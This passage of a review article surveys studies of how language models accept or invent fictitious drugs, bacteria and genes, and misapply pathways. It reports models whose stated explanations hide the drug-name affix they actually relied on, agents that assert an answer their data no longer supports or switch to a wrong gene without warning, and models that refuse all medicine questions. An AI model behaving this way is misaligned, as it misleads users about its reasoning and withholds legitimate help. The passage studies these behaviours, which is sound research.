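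The sample has one drug for each affix on the list, so a drug from a tiny experimental class counts as much as ampicillin. The share of no-signal drugs would probably be smaller among the medicines patients usually ask about.

Olmo's training data is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug appears in it. They compared these counts with the drugs' scores using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two orderings are unrelated. Drugs that appeared more often tended to have higher holistic scores in both tasks (0.17 and 0.19). They also tended to have lower affix scores in the multiple-choice task (−0.21), but in the open-ended task the correlation was close to zero (−0.06) and not significant.

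Ai2 concludes that the rarer a drug was in training, the more the model's answers seemed to depend on the affix in its name. This is true only of the multiple-choice task, where frequency explains only a small part of the differences between drugs.

The order in which Olmo 3 learned about drugs is consistent with this explanation. Mo and colleagues tested 50 affix-dependent and 50 holistic drugs on saved copies of the model from different points in its training. The model learned to associate affixes with drug classes before it learned the individual drugs. An affix is a pattern that many names share, whereas facts about one drug are more like birthdays, which a model can only memorise.

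### Facts borrowed from similar drugs

A model can reasonably guess from the ending "-cillin" that a drug is an antibiotic. If it then adds a mechanism, trial results and side effects, it may be inventing them, because these differ between drugs of the same class and can't be inferred from the name alone.

For example, Olmo 3 was asked whether antazoline, a real antihistamine, works for allergic conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye. The model wrongly described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works, and warned people with high blood pressure against it. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52, so fictitious names with the same affix tended to convince the model more than "antazoline" did.

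Olmo 3 also made errors about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug with an affix score of 1.43. It gave seliciclib the targets and trial evidence of other drugs ending in "-ciclib", including a trial it called "MONALISA", apparently a misspelling of the MONALEESA trials of ribociclib. It also gave seliciclib the code ABT-199, which belongs to the leukaemia drug venetoclax. The affix can't explain that error, because the two drugs' names end differently.

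These drugs are real, so the answers are unsupported claims about them rather than fabrications. Mo and colleagues give them only as examples, so it is unclear how common such borrowing is. Borrowing could also explain why a description of a fictitious drug can sound so specific. Borrowed details are hard to catch because a reader who searches for the mechanism or the trial will find it, but for another drug.

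For contrast, Mo and colleagues picked minocycline and zolpidem, two drugs with high holistic scores, and judged that Olmo 3 had described both correctly. But in its zolpidem answer, Olmo 3 names "Zolpimistine" as an extended-release version of the drug. No such product appears to exist, though there is a zolpidem mouth spray called Zolpimist. A high holistic score shows that a model recognises a drug's name, but the model can still invent another name in the same answer.

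Models' explanations seldom mention the affix they rely on. Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their choices in the multiple-choice task for 70 affix-dependent drugs and a fake version of each. Two annotators independently recorded whether each explanation mentioned the affix, and disagreed on only one.

| Model | Real names: chose the fitting definition | Of these, mentioned the affix | Fake names: chose the fitting definition | Of these, mentioned the affix |
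|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 56 of 70 | 3 | 26 of 70 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51 of 70 | 3 | 41 of 70 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 of 70 | 1 | 42 of 70 | 2 |

With real names, an explanation that leaves out the affix is only weak evidence of a hidden shortcut, since the model may also know the drug and explain its choice from that knowledge. With fake names, only the affix could have led the models to the right definition, but they mentioned it in just 22 of 109 explanations. Most of the others must give reasons other than the real one. Olmo 3 was a partial exception, as it mentioned the affix in nearly half of its explanations for fake names.

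### Where the affix acts inside a model

To find where in a model the affix has its effect, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying a piece of the model's internal activity from one run into another. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe the method as three passes through the model. Applied to dimicillin, they would go like this:

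1. The model reads the question about dimicillin, and the researchers save its activity at every layer and every token.
2. It reads the same question about dimiglimto, and gives a low probability to the antibiotic definition.
3. It reads the dimiglimto question again, but this time the researchers overwrite its activity at one layer and one token with the saved activity from the first pass.

If the probability of "antibiotic" rises in the third pass, the activity at that layer and token carries information from the affix. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where that information is carried.

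Mo and colleagues did this for 168 sets of names covering 56 affixes. In Olmo 3, restoring the affix had the most effect at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10 of 32, and at the last token of the whole question, in later layers. Restoring the real stem instead had much less effect. The model apparently infers a class from the affix early on, while processing the name, and then passes it to the point where the answer begins.

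The map for Qwen2.5 looked much the same, as did the map for Meditron3 in the multiple-choice task. Mo and colleagues could not usefully test Meditron3 in the other task, because it accepts nearly everything there.

They also compared patching in the full real name with patching in only its affix. The two had nearly the same effect for affix-dependent drugs, but the full name had a larger effect for holistic drugs. This supports the scores, which come from the models' outputs alone.

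The affix's influence can also be strengthened or weakened. Mo and colleagues trained an algorithm to find a single direction in Olmo 3's activity that separates fake names the model accepts from fake names it rejects. When they pushed the activity in layer 8 one way along this direction, 84% of the answers that had strongly favoured the affix's definition changed to "non-existent drug". When they pushed it the other way, 76% of the strong rejections became acceptances. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect. They tested only fake names, so it is unclear whether the push towards rejection would also make the model reject real drugs.

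Khwaja and colleagues found that early layers also matter in Llama 3.1 8B and a related biomedical model, OpenBioLLM-8B. They asked the models which of two compounds belongs to a class such as "vasoconstrictor agents", and patched the class name instead of a drug name. The strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the class name, not from the last token. This need not conflict with the Olmo 3 result, because an affix usually sits at the end of a drug's name, while the informative part of a class name can be anywhere.

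They also conclude that the meaning of a drug class is already present before the first layer, since a simple classifier could distinguish two classes using the sum of their tokens. But the class names are spelled differently, so a classifier could succeed without using their meaning.

Nobody has shown that the strongest models work this way. Patching requires access to a model's internal activity, and the three scores require its token probabilities, which many companies do not release. The full internal analysis covers only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Larger models have probably learned about more individual drugs and so rely less on the affix for real ones, but in the multiple-choice task they also relied on affixes more readily for fake names.

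### Swapping brand and generic names

Researchers had noticed earlier that a drug's name can change a model's answer even when the drug stays the same. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) took questions from two medical exam benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced generic drug names with brand names, for example acetaminophen with Tylenol. Physicians checked the new questions and removed any that the swap had made incorrect or ambiguous. The resulting test is called RABBITS.

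Accuracy was 4% lower on average when the questions used brand names instead of generic names, and the drop ranged from 1% to 10% depending on the model. Llama 3 70B, one of the better open models of the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. A model that treated a drug's brand and generic names as equivalent should have scored the same on both versions. The larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so the drop was not due to ignorance of the brand names.

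Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the benchmark questions, which use generic names far more often than brand names. They found that Dolma, a large public training corpus, contains text from 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of those in MedMCQA. However, scores fell further on MedMCQA despite its smaller overlap, which counts against this explanation. An early Olmo model trained only on Dolma scored just 31% on MedQA, and its score did not drop after the swap, so it can hardly have memorised the answers.

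Scores may also fall when a brand name replaces a generic one because brand names rarely contain the standard affix, which is a clue to the drug's class. Gallifant and colleagues did not test this, but a simple test would be to check whether scores fall most for drugs with high affix scores.

The models in RABBITS are now old, but names still influence newer ones. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each combination of disease and active ingredient had several products, but on average 97.5% of the models' first choices went to a single one. The models also tended to prefer brand-name products to generics, which could raise the cost of treatment considerably if doctors followed their advice.

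## How often do models accept or invent drugs?

In one large test of fictitious medicines, the models that discussed medicines at all accepted between 4% and 96% of the fictitious ones. Rates differ in other tests, and they depend so much on test design that an average would be meaningless. How often models invent drugs is even harder to quantify. A few studies mention nonexistent drugs in models' answers, or allow a rough upper limit on how common they were, but none of these studies gives a rate.

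### Medicine names made from real ones

For their HalluLens benchmark of April 2025, Bang and colleagues invented 2,000 medicine names by swapping words between the names on a list of 250,000 real medicines. For example, "A Forte" and "B Plus" could yield "A Plus". They checked that each new name was not already on the list.

The method is fast and can produce fresh names for every run, so developers can't train a model on the test. But the list is the only evidence that a name is fictitious. The list is far longer than WHO's list of substances, so most of its entries must be products, and a product missing from it may still be on sale somewhere. A mixed name can also contain a real brand name. If a model then describes that brand, the test counts the answer as an error, though a pharmacist might also have assumed that the brand was meant.

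Bang and colleagues asked about each name with one of ten questions worded as if the medicine existed, such as "Can you describe the medicine...?" Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer treated the medicine as real. Its verdicts matched human annotators' on about 95% of 440 answers, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

The first column of figures below shows the results for medicines. The other two columns come from a separate part of HalluLens, which has 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia that a model should be able to answer.

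| Model | Accepted fictitious medicines | Declined answerable questions | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.2% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.5% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.0% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
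| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.6% | 63.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 95.7% | 1.1% | 24.2% |

A model that declines nearly every question will rarely accept a fictitious drug, but it will also rarely be useful. The two rates of zero belong to the Gemma models, which refuse to give information about any medicine, real or not. Bang and colleagues assigned them this rate after checking a sample of their answers. Llama 3.1 8B has the next lowest rate, but it also declined 83% of the ordinary questions.

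GPT-4o's result is more impressive than its place in the middle of the table suggests. It declined only 4% of the answerable questions, about as few as the Mistral models, but accepted only about a fifth of the fictitious medicines, while the Mistral models accepted nearly all of them. A general tendency to decline questions can't explain that gap, so GPT-4o must have been better at detecting unfamiliar names.

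A newer version of a model can be worse at rejecting fictitious medicines. Llama 3.3 70B accepted more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, though it got more of the Wikipedia questions right. It also declined far fewer questions. Meta may have made the newer version more likely to answer, which would help on questions that have an answer but also lead it to accept more fictitious medicines.

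HalluLens does not ask the same questions about real medicines, so we can't tell how much of a low acceptance rate comes from recognising fictitious names and how much from a general reluctance to talk about drugs. Mo and colleagues did include real names in their experiment with affixes.

They also looked at what models write after accepting a fictitious drug. Two annotators, one with a medical background, tried to trace every claim in 70 such answers to a real drug. They could trace all of the claims in 22 answers, some in 33 and none in 15. Often the model had taken the fictitious name for an alias or brand name of a real drug and described that drug instead, sometimes adding made-up details.

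*Drug or Pokémon?*, a January preprint by Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), analyses how well language models detect fabricated medications, which it treats as a question of medication safety.

### Invented details in patient cases

A direct question about a medicine draws attention to its name. In a hospital, a wrong name is more likely to appear in the middle of a long note, when the question is about something else. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* by giving six models 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented medical detail.

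The invented details in the study were diseases, symptoms and tests, not drugs, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives "Casper-Lew Syndrome" and "renal stormblood rebound echo" as examples. The study is still relevant because it is among the best-known measurements of how often models accept invented medical details, and people could easily cite its figures as if they applied to drugs.

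Omar and colleagues counted a case as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. Rates ranged from 50% to 82%, with a mean of 66%. When they added a line to the prompt warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, the mean fell to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. (The range of 50% to 82% must therefore leave out the runs with the warning.)

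In the press release, one of the senior researchers says that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". This slightly overstates the overall effect, since the mean error rate across the six models fell by a third, though GPT-4o's fell by more than half. Every case contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't show whether the warning makes models doubt real diseases and tests.

Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, made no significant difference. If models elaborated on invented details only by chance, a lower temperature should have helped. HalluLens also suggests that chance alone doesn't explain these errors. Bang and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of zero, where it always chooses the likeliest token, and some still accepted nearly every fictitious medicine.

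Models were slightly more likely to elaborate on the invented detail when the case was short, possibly because a short case gave them fewer other details to write about.

Invented drugs could have produced either higher or lower rates in these cases. A drug name often has an affix from which a model can infer what to write, whereas "renal stormblood rebound echo" sounds odd even to a layperson. On the other hand, many real syndromes are named after people, so "Casper-Lew Syndrome" sounds plausible. Symptoms and signs also have no equivalent of WHO's list for drugs, so a careful model would have less basis for rejecting an invented one.

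In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 for the same weakness and for bias between social groups. GPT-5 elaborated on invented details in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, according to a summary by the software vendor Respan. These second-hand figures deserve some caution, but a higher rate in a newer model would not be surprising after Llama 3.3. Both GPT models are now old, and neither result is much of a guide to their successors.

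### Why the rates cannot be averaged

GPT-4o accepted 22% of the fictitious medicines in HalluLens. In Omar's patient cases, it accepted 53% of the invented details, or 23% with the warning. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the tests differ enough to explain most of the gap.

A dentistry test is a useful comparison, though it does not concern drugs. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist.

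| Test | Invented item | How the prompt presents it | What counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Medicine name mixed from real ones | Asks for information about it | Writing as if the medicine exists |
| Omar and colleagues | Disease, symptom or test | Includes it in a patient case | Elaborating on it |
| Mo and colleagues, multiple-choice | Drug name with a real affix | Asks what it is and offers "non-existent drug" as an answer | Choosing the definition that fits the affix |
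| Mo and colleagues, open-ended | Drug name with a real affix | Asks whether it suits a condition | Discussing it in a medical context |
| Allaf and Ozcan | Something nonexistent in orthodontics | Names it in a question | Any substantive elaboration |

The acceptance rate depends strongly on how plausible the name is, as dimicillin and dimiglimto showed. A team could raise the rate by choosing affixes that models readily recognize, or lower it by using gibberish. HalluLens names fall somewhere in between. They consist of real words, but the combination may look odd, such as a brand of eye drops paired with a word that normally describes a tablet.

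Prompts also differ in how easy they make it to abstain. The option "non-existent drug" raises the possibility that the drug isn't real, and Omar's warning has much the same effect. The HalluLens prompts make abstaining harder because they are worded as if the medicine exists. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that HalluLens would produce higher rates than a multiple-choice test with the same names.

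The rates also depend on what counts as acceptance. If an answer guesses the drug's class and labels this as a guess, Mo and colleagues' judge could still count it as acceptance, and it might also be substantive elaboration under Allaf and Ozcan's rule. In a patient case, a model can also ignore the invented detail and discuss the rest. Omar's definition doesn't count this as a hallucination, even though the model hasn't pointed out that the detail is false. HalluLens questions are only about the medicine, so a model has to accept the name, decline or object.

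A rate measured without web search may not hold for the same model with search. Search can show that a name appears nowhere online, but it can also lead the model to a similar name and make a mistaken identity more convincing. It also makes published test names less reliable. A model that looks up dimicillin today may find the paper it was invented for, and would then pass the test without being any more careful about unfamiliar drugs.

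The safest comparisons are between models in the same test, or between two conditions for the same model, such as Omar's prompts with and without the warning. Even these comparisons need care when some models decline to answer far more often than others, as the HalluLens results show.

### Drugs that models invent themselves

To measure how often a model invents drugs, a study must thoroughly check every drug name in the model's free-text answers and count the total number of names. None of the following studies does both.

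The most direct report comes from *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), which tested ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi 2.6, Qwen 3.5 and Doubao 2.0 on 480 questions from China's 2024 licensing exam for pharmacists. The tests ran on 8 and 9 April 2026, and all five models passed, with scores between 72.5% and 89.6%. In one sentence of the discussion, the researchers report that several models invented drug names, dosages or adverse reactions when they answered obscure or detailed questions.

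The researchers give no count or examples, and they do not separate invented drugs from invented dosages of real ones. It is also unclear where the names appeared, because the exam is multiple-choice and the prompt told the models to reply with only the letter of the right option. Perhaps some models added explanations anyway, or perhaps the researchers noticed the names outside the scored test. The remark is evidence that fairly recent models sometimes invent drugs, but it can't be turned into a percentage of the 2,400 answers.

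In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT generate pairs of diseases and related drugs, giving it an example of the format they wanted. They then looked up each drug in ChEBI, a database of chemical compounds. About 90% of the drug names matched a ChEBI name exactly, and 91% matched either a name or a listed synonym.

If those matches are right, at most 9% of the names were invented. The true share could be far lower, even zero, because ChEBI doesn't include every real drug. It focuses on small molecules, so it may well not include an antibody drug. A real drug would also fail to match if ChatGPT wrote its name in an unusual way.

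The symptom results show that an unmatched term is not necessarily an invented one. Only 61% of the symptoms that ChatGPT generated matched the symptom database, but when Hamed and colleagues examined the failures, they found everyday wording, such as "sad mood" where the database has "depression", and not invented symptoms. Their abstract nevertheless calls the match rates "accuracy", which could lead readers to count every unmatched term as an error.

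They also searched abstracts in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, for each pair of disease and drug. They found 90% of the pairs in abstracts from 2020 to 2024, up from 86% in abstracts from 2009 to 2014. A match is useful evidence that the drug exists, because few invented names would appear with the right disease, but it is poor evidence that the drug treats the disease, since the abstract may report that the treatment failed. Hamed and colleagues sensibly call the remaining pairs unverified, not wrong.

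Most of the names ChatGPT generated were fine, but the database identifiers it generated for them were often invalid or redundant. Identifiers follow no pattern that a model could learn. For anyone using a model to fill a database, invented identifiers are probably a bigger concern than invented drugs.

Specialists who assess models' advice also seem to find few invented drugs. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, published in late 2025, four experts assessed treatment recommendations, and most of the hallucinations they discussed did not involve nonexistent drugs or references. For instance, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested zoledronic acid every six months for three years. Zoledronic acid is a real drug, but that schedule is for osteoporosis, and cancer patients usually get the drug every 3 to 12 weeks. One expert called this a hallucination and the other three called it incorrect, so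 even a careful count of hallucinations can vary between assessors.

Newer models still add drug information that they have no good basis for. *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. Over roughly 600 runs each, GPT-5.6 made 600 fabricated entries about medications, Claude Opus 5 made 549, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 530 and Muse Spark 1.2 made 446, which is close to one per run for most of them.

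Most of these entries were wrong generic names. The prescriptions never state the generic name, so the models had to infer it from the other details. Indian brands probably appear less often in training data than American ones such as Tylenol, which would make them harder to match to a generic name. A wrong generic name is usually the name of another real drug, so these errors are more likely to be real drugs that the prescription doesn't support than invented ones. The wrong real drug may well be worse for a patient than an invented one, because a pharmacy can't dispense a drug that doesn't exist.

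## How often do models invent genes and species?

In a 2026 test of 57 language models on fictitious bacteria, a third of the answers indicated some knowledge of the species. The best model gave such an answer for 1 of 200 names and the worst for 184. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with fictitious gene symbols, so the evidence on genes comes from other kinds of error, most of which involve real genes.

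### Two hundred bacteria that do not exist

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) examined whether models could fill gaps in databases of bacterial traits, such as whether a species can move or form spores. A model that treats made-up species as real would be a poor choice for this work, so they invented 200 names, 50 of each of four kinds. According to Helmholtz HZI's page on the project, none of the names is in LPSN, the main registry of bacterial names, or in any other recognised database.

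| Kind of name | Example | What a model could infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Two English words | "Amber Field" | Nothing, and it does not look like a species |
| Invented genus and epithet | *Solispira lumina* | Perhaps a spiral shape, from "-spira" |
| Real genus, invented epithet | *Mycobacterium ferrum* | The traits that most mycobacteria share |
| Invented genus, real epithet | *Temporibacter coli* | Perhaps a link to the colon |

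The models had no web access and only had to rate their knowledge of each species as "limited", "moderate" or "extensive", or answer "NA". They were instructed to answer "NA" if the name did not belong to a real or recognised species or if there was no information to go on.

Models claimed some knowledge in 33.6% of the 11,399 answers. That average depends heavily on which models were tested, and these ranged from small open models of 2023 to the GPT-5 family. GPT-5-nano correctly rejected 99.5% of the names, GPT-5 97.5%, Grok 4 96% and Llama 3.2 3B only 8%.

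GPT-5-nano's result is partly due to general caution. When Münch and colleagues asked about 3,884 real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the other models. But some of those species are very obscure: *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had four Google results, against 118 million for *Escherichia coli*. "NA" is an honest answer for a species that a model has hardly ever encountered.

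The scoring is strict because it counts "limited" answers as errors. The prompt describes a "limited" species as one with few scientific articles, no complete genome and little presence in culture collections, and a model could easily give this answer for a name it has never seen. Helmholtz HZI calls these answers partial hallucinations. If only "moderate" and "extensive" answers count as errors, the rate falls to between 0% and 0.5% for the leading models but is still about 65% for the weakest ones.

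Llama 3 8B, a weak model, claimed knowledge of 98% of the names when the prompt did not mention "NA", and of 97.5% when the prompt offered "NA" as a way to abstain. A longer prompt that also defined each level of knowledge in numbers reduced this to 74%. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected nearly every name regardless of the prompt.

### Does the kind of name matter?

Münch and colleagues plot each model's answers separately for the four kinds of name, but they do not discuss how the kinds compare. Llama 3.2 3B, the worst model, rejected 16 names in all, so it must have claimed knowledge of at least 34 of the 50 pairs of English words. It evidently does not even check whether a name looks like a species.

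Better models probably have the most trouble with invented names that contain a real genus. A model can say a lot about *Mycobacterium ferrum* that is true of mycobacteria in general, just as it can describe dimicillin from the ending "-cillin".

Errors about real species suggest that models rely on the genus in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi* to biosafety level 3, which is for dangerous pathogens, although it belongs in level 1. Taxonomists had recently moved the species into *Brucella* from another genus, and several of its new relatives cause serious disease. Münch and colleagues think this is why the model overestimated the risk.

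Reliance on the genus may also explain why models do fairly well on species for which they rate their own knowledge as "limited". In the test of traits, their average balanced accuracy was 72.6% for species rated "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". Balanced accuracy gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. The ratings also varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as "extensive" for 1,391 real species, and GPT-4 for only 111.

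The trait test did not let models abstain, so any model that followed its instructions would have given *Solispira lumina* a shape, a biosafety level and eight other traits. This is why anyone using a model to fill a database has to ask for the self-rating first.

Münch and colleagues used language models to fill gaps in the records of real bacterial species. They kept only the traits of species that Grok 3 mini had rated "extensive", which gave 1,382 new entries. They checked a sample of new entries with a language model that could search the web. Among the "extensive" entries in the sample, 26 had a clear result, and the literature directly supported 21 of them. The remaining entries, about one in five, are in doubt, and checking names would not catch them because the species are real.

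### Real gene names, wrong identifiers

Models mostly name real genes when they can choose the genes. Hamed and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 5,000 pairs of diseases and genes. About 80% of the gene names matched the Gene Ontology, a curated vocabulary for what genes do, as did 96% of the biological processes that ChatGPT linked to them. The abstract gives 88–98% for "genetic information", but this looks more like the result for the disease names in the same pairs.

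At most a fifth of the gene names were therefore invented, and the true share is probably much smaller. Searching HGNC's symbols and aliases would have been a better test, because the Gene Ontology is not a registry of gene names. Also, 89% of the disease–gene pairs appeared together in at least one PubMed abstract from 2020 to 2024, which would be surprising if one gene in five did not exist. Some of those matches may be accidental, because gene symbols are short and can have other meanings.

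Hamed and colleagues show three examples, *ACE*, *INS* and *IL4*, which are among the best-known human genes. When the prompt doesn't specify which genes to name, a model will tend to name ones that occur often in its training data.

Models do much worse when a question requires them to name a particular gene. Shang, Liao and colleagues tested ten models and setups on 1,600 questions, 100 for each of 16 tasks, in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (*Briefings in Bioinformatics*, 2025). They collected three answers to each question from each model or setup and graded all 48,000 answers by hand.

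One task gives an old or alternative name for a gene and asks for the official symbol. Another gives an identifier from the genome database Ensembl, such as ENSG00000141510, and asks for the symbol (here *TP53*). GPT-4o's accuracy on the identifier questions rose from 1% without web access to 99% with it. It also made substantially fewer errors on alternative names when it had web access.

Shang and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, but they are not necessarily fabrications. The grading recorded only whether the symbol was correct, and a wrong symbol may well belong to another real gene. The result shows that GPT-4o rarely recalled an identifier and rarely said when it couldn't. Models often said that they could not work out where a raw DNA sequence came from, but they seldom did so for identifiers, perhaps because tracing a sequence seems to require software, while an identifier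 seems like a fact one might know.

Web access helps only if the answer is easy to find online. GPT-4o was wrong about the chromosome of almost every single-letter DNA variant in the test, with or without web access. A version connected to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) got them all right.

### Why identifiers are harder than names

A gene's name usually describes something about the gene, and scientists repeat it in papers about it. The name "interleukin 4" also follows a pattern, so a model that has learned about other interleukins can produce it without memorising every letter. An identifier such as ENSG00000141510, which refers to *TP53*, doesn't describe the gene, and most papers on the gene don't include it.

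An identifier also has to be exactly right, because one wrong digit makes it refer to another gene or to nothing, whereas a slightly wrong gene name is often still recognisable. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the last six digits right, its chance of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

Hamed and colleagues give no rate for ChatGPT's invalid identifiers. People also get identifiers wrong. The text of Hamed's paper correctly gives DOID:10763 for hypertension, but the reference list labels the same number "lung cancer".

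Identifiers are harder to recall than names but easier to look up, because each one refers to a single record, while genes can share an alias. *GeneGPT*, an earlier paper about a model with access to NCBI's databases, reports 100% accuracy on Ensembl identifiers and 84% on alternative names. A lookup immediately shows whether an identifier exists, but the reader must also compare the names to notice that it belongs to another gene.

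### Genes that few people have studied

Models are trained on hardly any text about obscure genes, so these genes are a little like fictitious ones. To see how this affects answers, Huang and colleagues tested 27 models, none newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on genes that have a proper symbol and genes that have only a temporary "LOC" label. Accuracy was substantially lower for the "LOC" genes.

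They suggest two reasons. The "LOC" genes appear in far fewer papers, and their labels, unlike many proper symbols, give no clue to what the genes do. The comparison can't separate these effects, but the second resembles what Mo and colleagues found with drug affixes.

When the databases record no alternative name or no chromosome for a gene, the correct option is "no right answer". Within each model family, larger and newer models tended to do better. Most models were better at recognising that a gene had no recorded alternative name than that it had no recorded chromosome. Open questions would probably produce more errors, since nothing in them would suggest that the answer might not exist.

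Training on biomedical text did not reliably improve scores. MedGemma 27B scored 41 out of 100 across all the gene tasks, compared with 48 for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. Huang and colleagues think that medical papers and clinical notes contain too few of the detailed facts found in gene databases.

One of their tasks comes close to measuring invention. Models had to list the Gene Ontology terms that apply to a gene, and any term that did not match an official one counted as hallucinated. Models made more of these errors when given abstracts of papers about the gene. But many of the unmatched terms may be loose descriptions of real processes, because abstracts do not always use the official vocabulary.

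### Genes that are not on the list

Doctors looking for the cause of a rare disease often have a list of candidate genes, which a model can rank. Any gene the model adds to the list is easy to spot. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* (2025) reports that models sometimes added genes but more often left out some of the listed genes, in up to 56% of cases. An added gene may well exist, so the rate of additions is not a rate of fabrication.

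In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tried the reverse and removed a gene. In October 2026 they tested AI agents (language models that write and run their own code) on 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. One question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. Zhang and Li deleted *PECAM1*, the correct answer, from the data and asked again.

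In all 16 runs, the agent still answered *PECAM1*. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but chose it as "the only option left". In three runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that the data could not settle the question but also chose *PECAM1*.

*PECAM1* is a real gene and a standard marker of endothelial cells, so the agents did not fabricate anything. Their answer was true, but the data they had did not support it. Their choice is also understandable, because they had to pick one of four genes and the other three are well-known markers of other cells. When Zhang and Li added the option to answer that the data were insufficient, Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often once the evidence was gone, and their accuracy on intact data did not change.

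Zhang and Li deleted a gene in nine of the 18 questions. Their averages imply that the three Claude models reported a lack of support in about a third of those runs, and still earned 78% of the marks for the original answer. When *ITLN1* was missing, however, the agents usually chose a different gene and never reported that the data could not support an answer. This is arguably worse than choosing *PECAM1*, because the new answer was wrong and came without a warning.

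Gene names strongly influenced the agents' answers. In ten questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene symbol with a meaningless code. Claude agents that saw only the question answered correctly 87% of the time with the real names and 27% of the time, close to chance, with the codes. Zhang and Li also altered the data to point to a different answer, for example by swapping the values of *PECAM1* and another gene. The agents followed the altered data in 58% of runs when they could see the real names and in 93% when they could not. They could analyse the data, but they often relied instead on what they already knew about a named gene.

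### What the bacteria can and cannot stand in for

All of these gene tests use real genes. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, a review from June 2026, lists invented gene names among the main risks in its field but doesn't measure how often models produce them. The closest general test is PhantomBench, which uses made-up terms. For example, Jung and Gonen blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

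That method does not suit gene symbols, which are mostly short strings of letters and digits, because a random string could easily be an old alias of a human gene or a symbol from another species. It would be safer to extend a real gene family. For example, *POPDC1* exists, so a tester could ask about a made-up "POPDC9" after checking that it isn't a current, previous or alias symbol.

The results for bacteria are a reasonable guide to some of what such a test would find. A model could infer roughly what kind of gene to describe from the root "POPDC", just as it can infer what kind of bacterium to describe from *Mycobacterium*. Models would probably also differ widely, and the best would probably reject most of the fictitious symbols if the prompt gave them that option.

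The results for bacteria are a poor guide to the actual rate for genes, however, because Münch and colleagues asked models directly how much they knew and mentioned that the name might not be real. A researcher is more likely to ask a question that presumes the gene exists, such as what POPDC9 does in heart muscle. The results also don't show how often models invent a species or gene unprompted, because all the names were in the questions.

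A fair test would also need real genes with "LOC" labels. Otherwise, a model could do very well just by answering "NA" to every symbol it did not recognise.

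## Do models invent pathways, or misapply real ones?

On the evidence so far, models misapply real pathways far more often than they invent them. In the most detailed test, GPT-4.1 named a real pathway in 96.7% of its claims, but the genes in the question supported only 70.8% of them.

Two chatbot answers from January 2025 illustrate the difference between inventing a pathway and misapplying a real one. Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, asked free chatbots which KEGG pathways certain genes belong to. For *TUBA1A*, ChatGPT answered "Microtubule dynamics", a real process but apparently not the title of any KEGG pathway. For *MMP12*, Grok answered "ECM-receptor interaction", which is a KEGG pathway, but according to Forero, *MMP12* does not belong to any.

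### From a gene list to a pathway

Many biology experiments produce a list of genes, such as genes that are more active in infected cells than in healthy ones, or genes whose proteins bind to each other. Researchers assume that these genes do some job together and want to know what it is.

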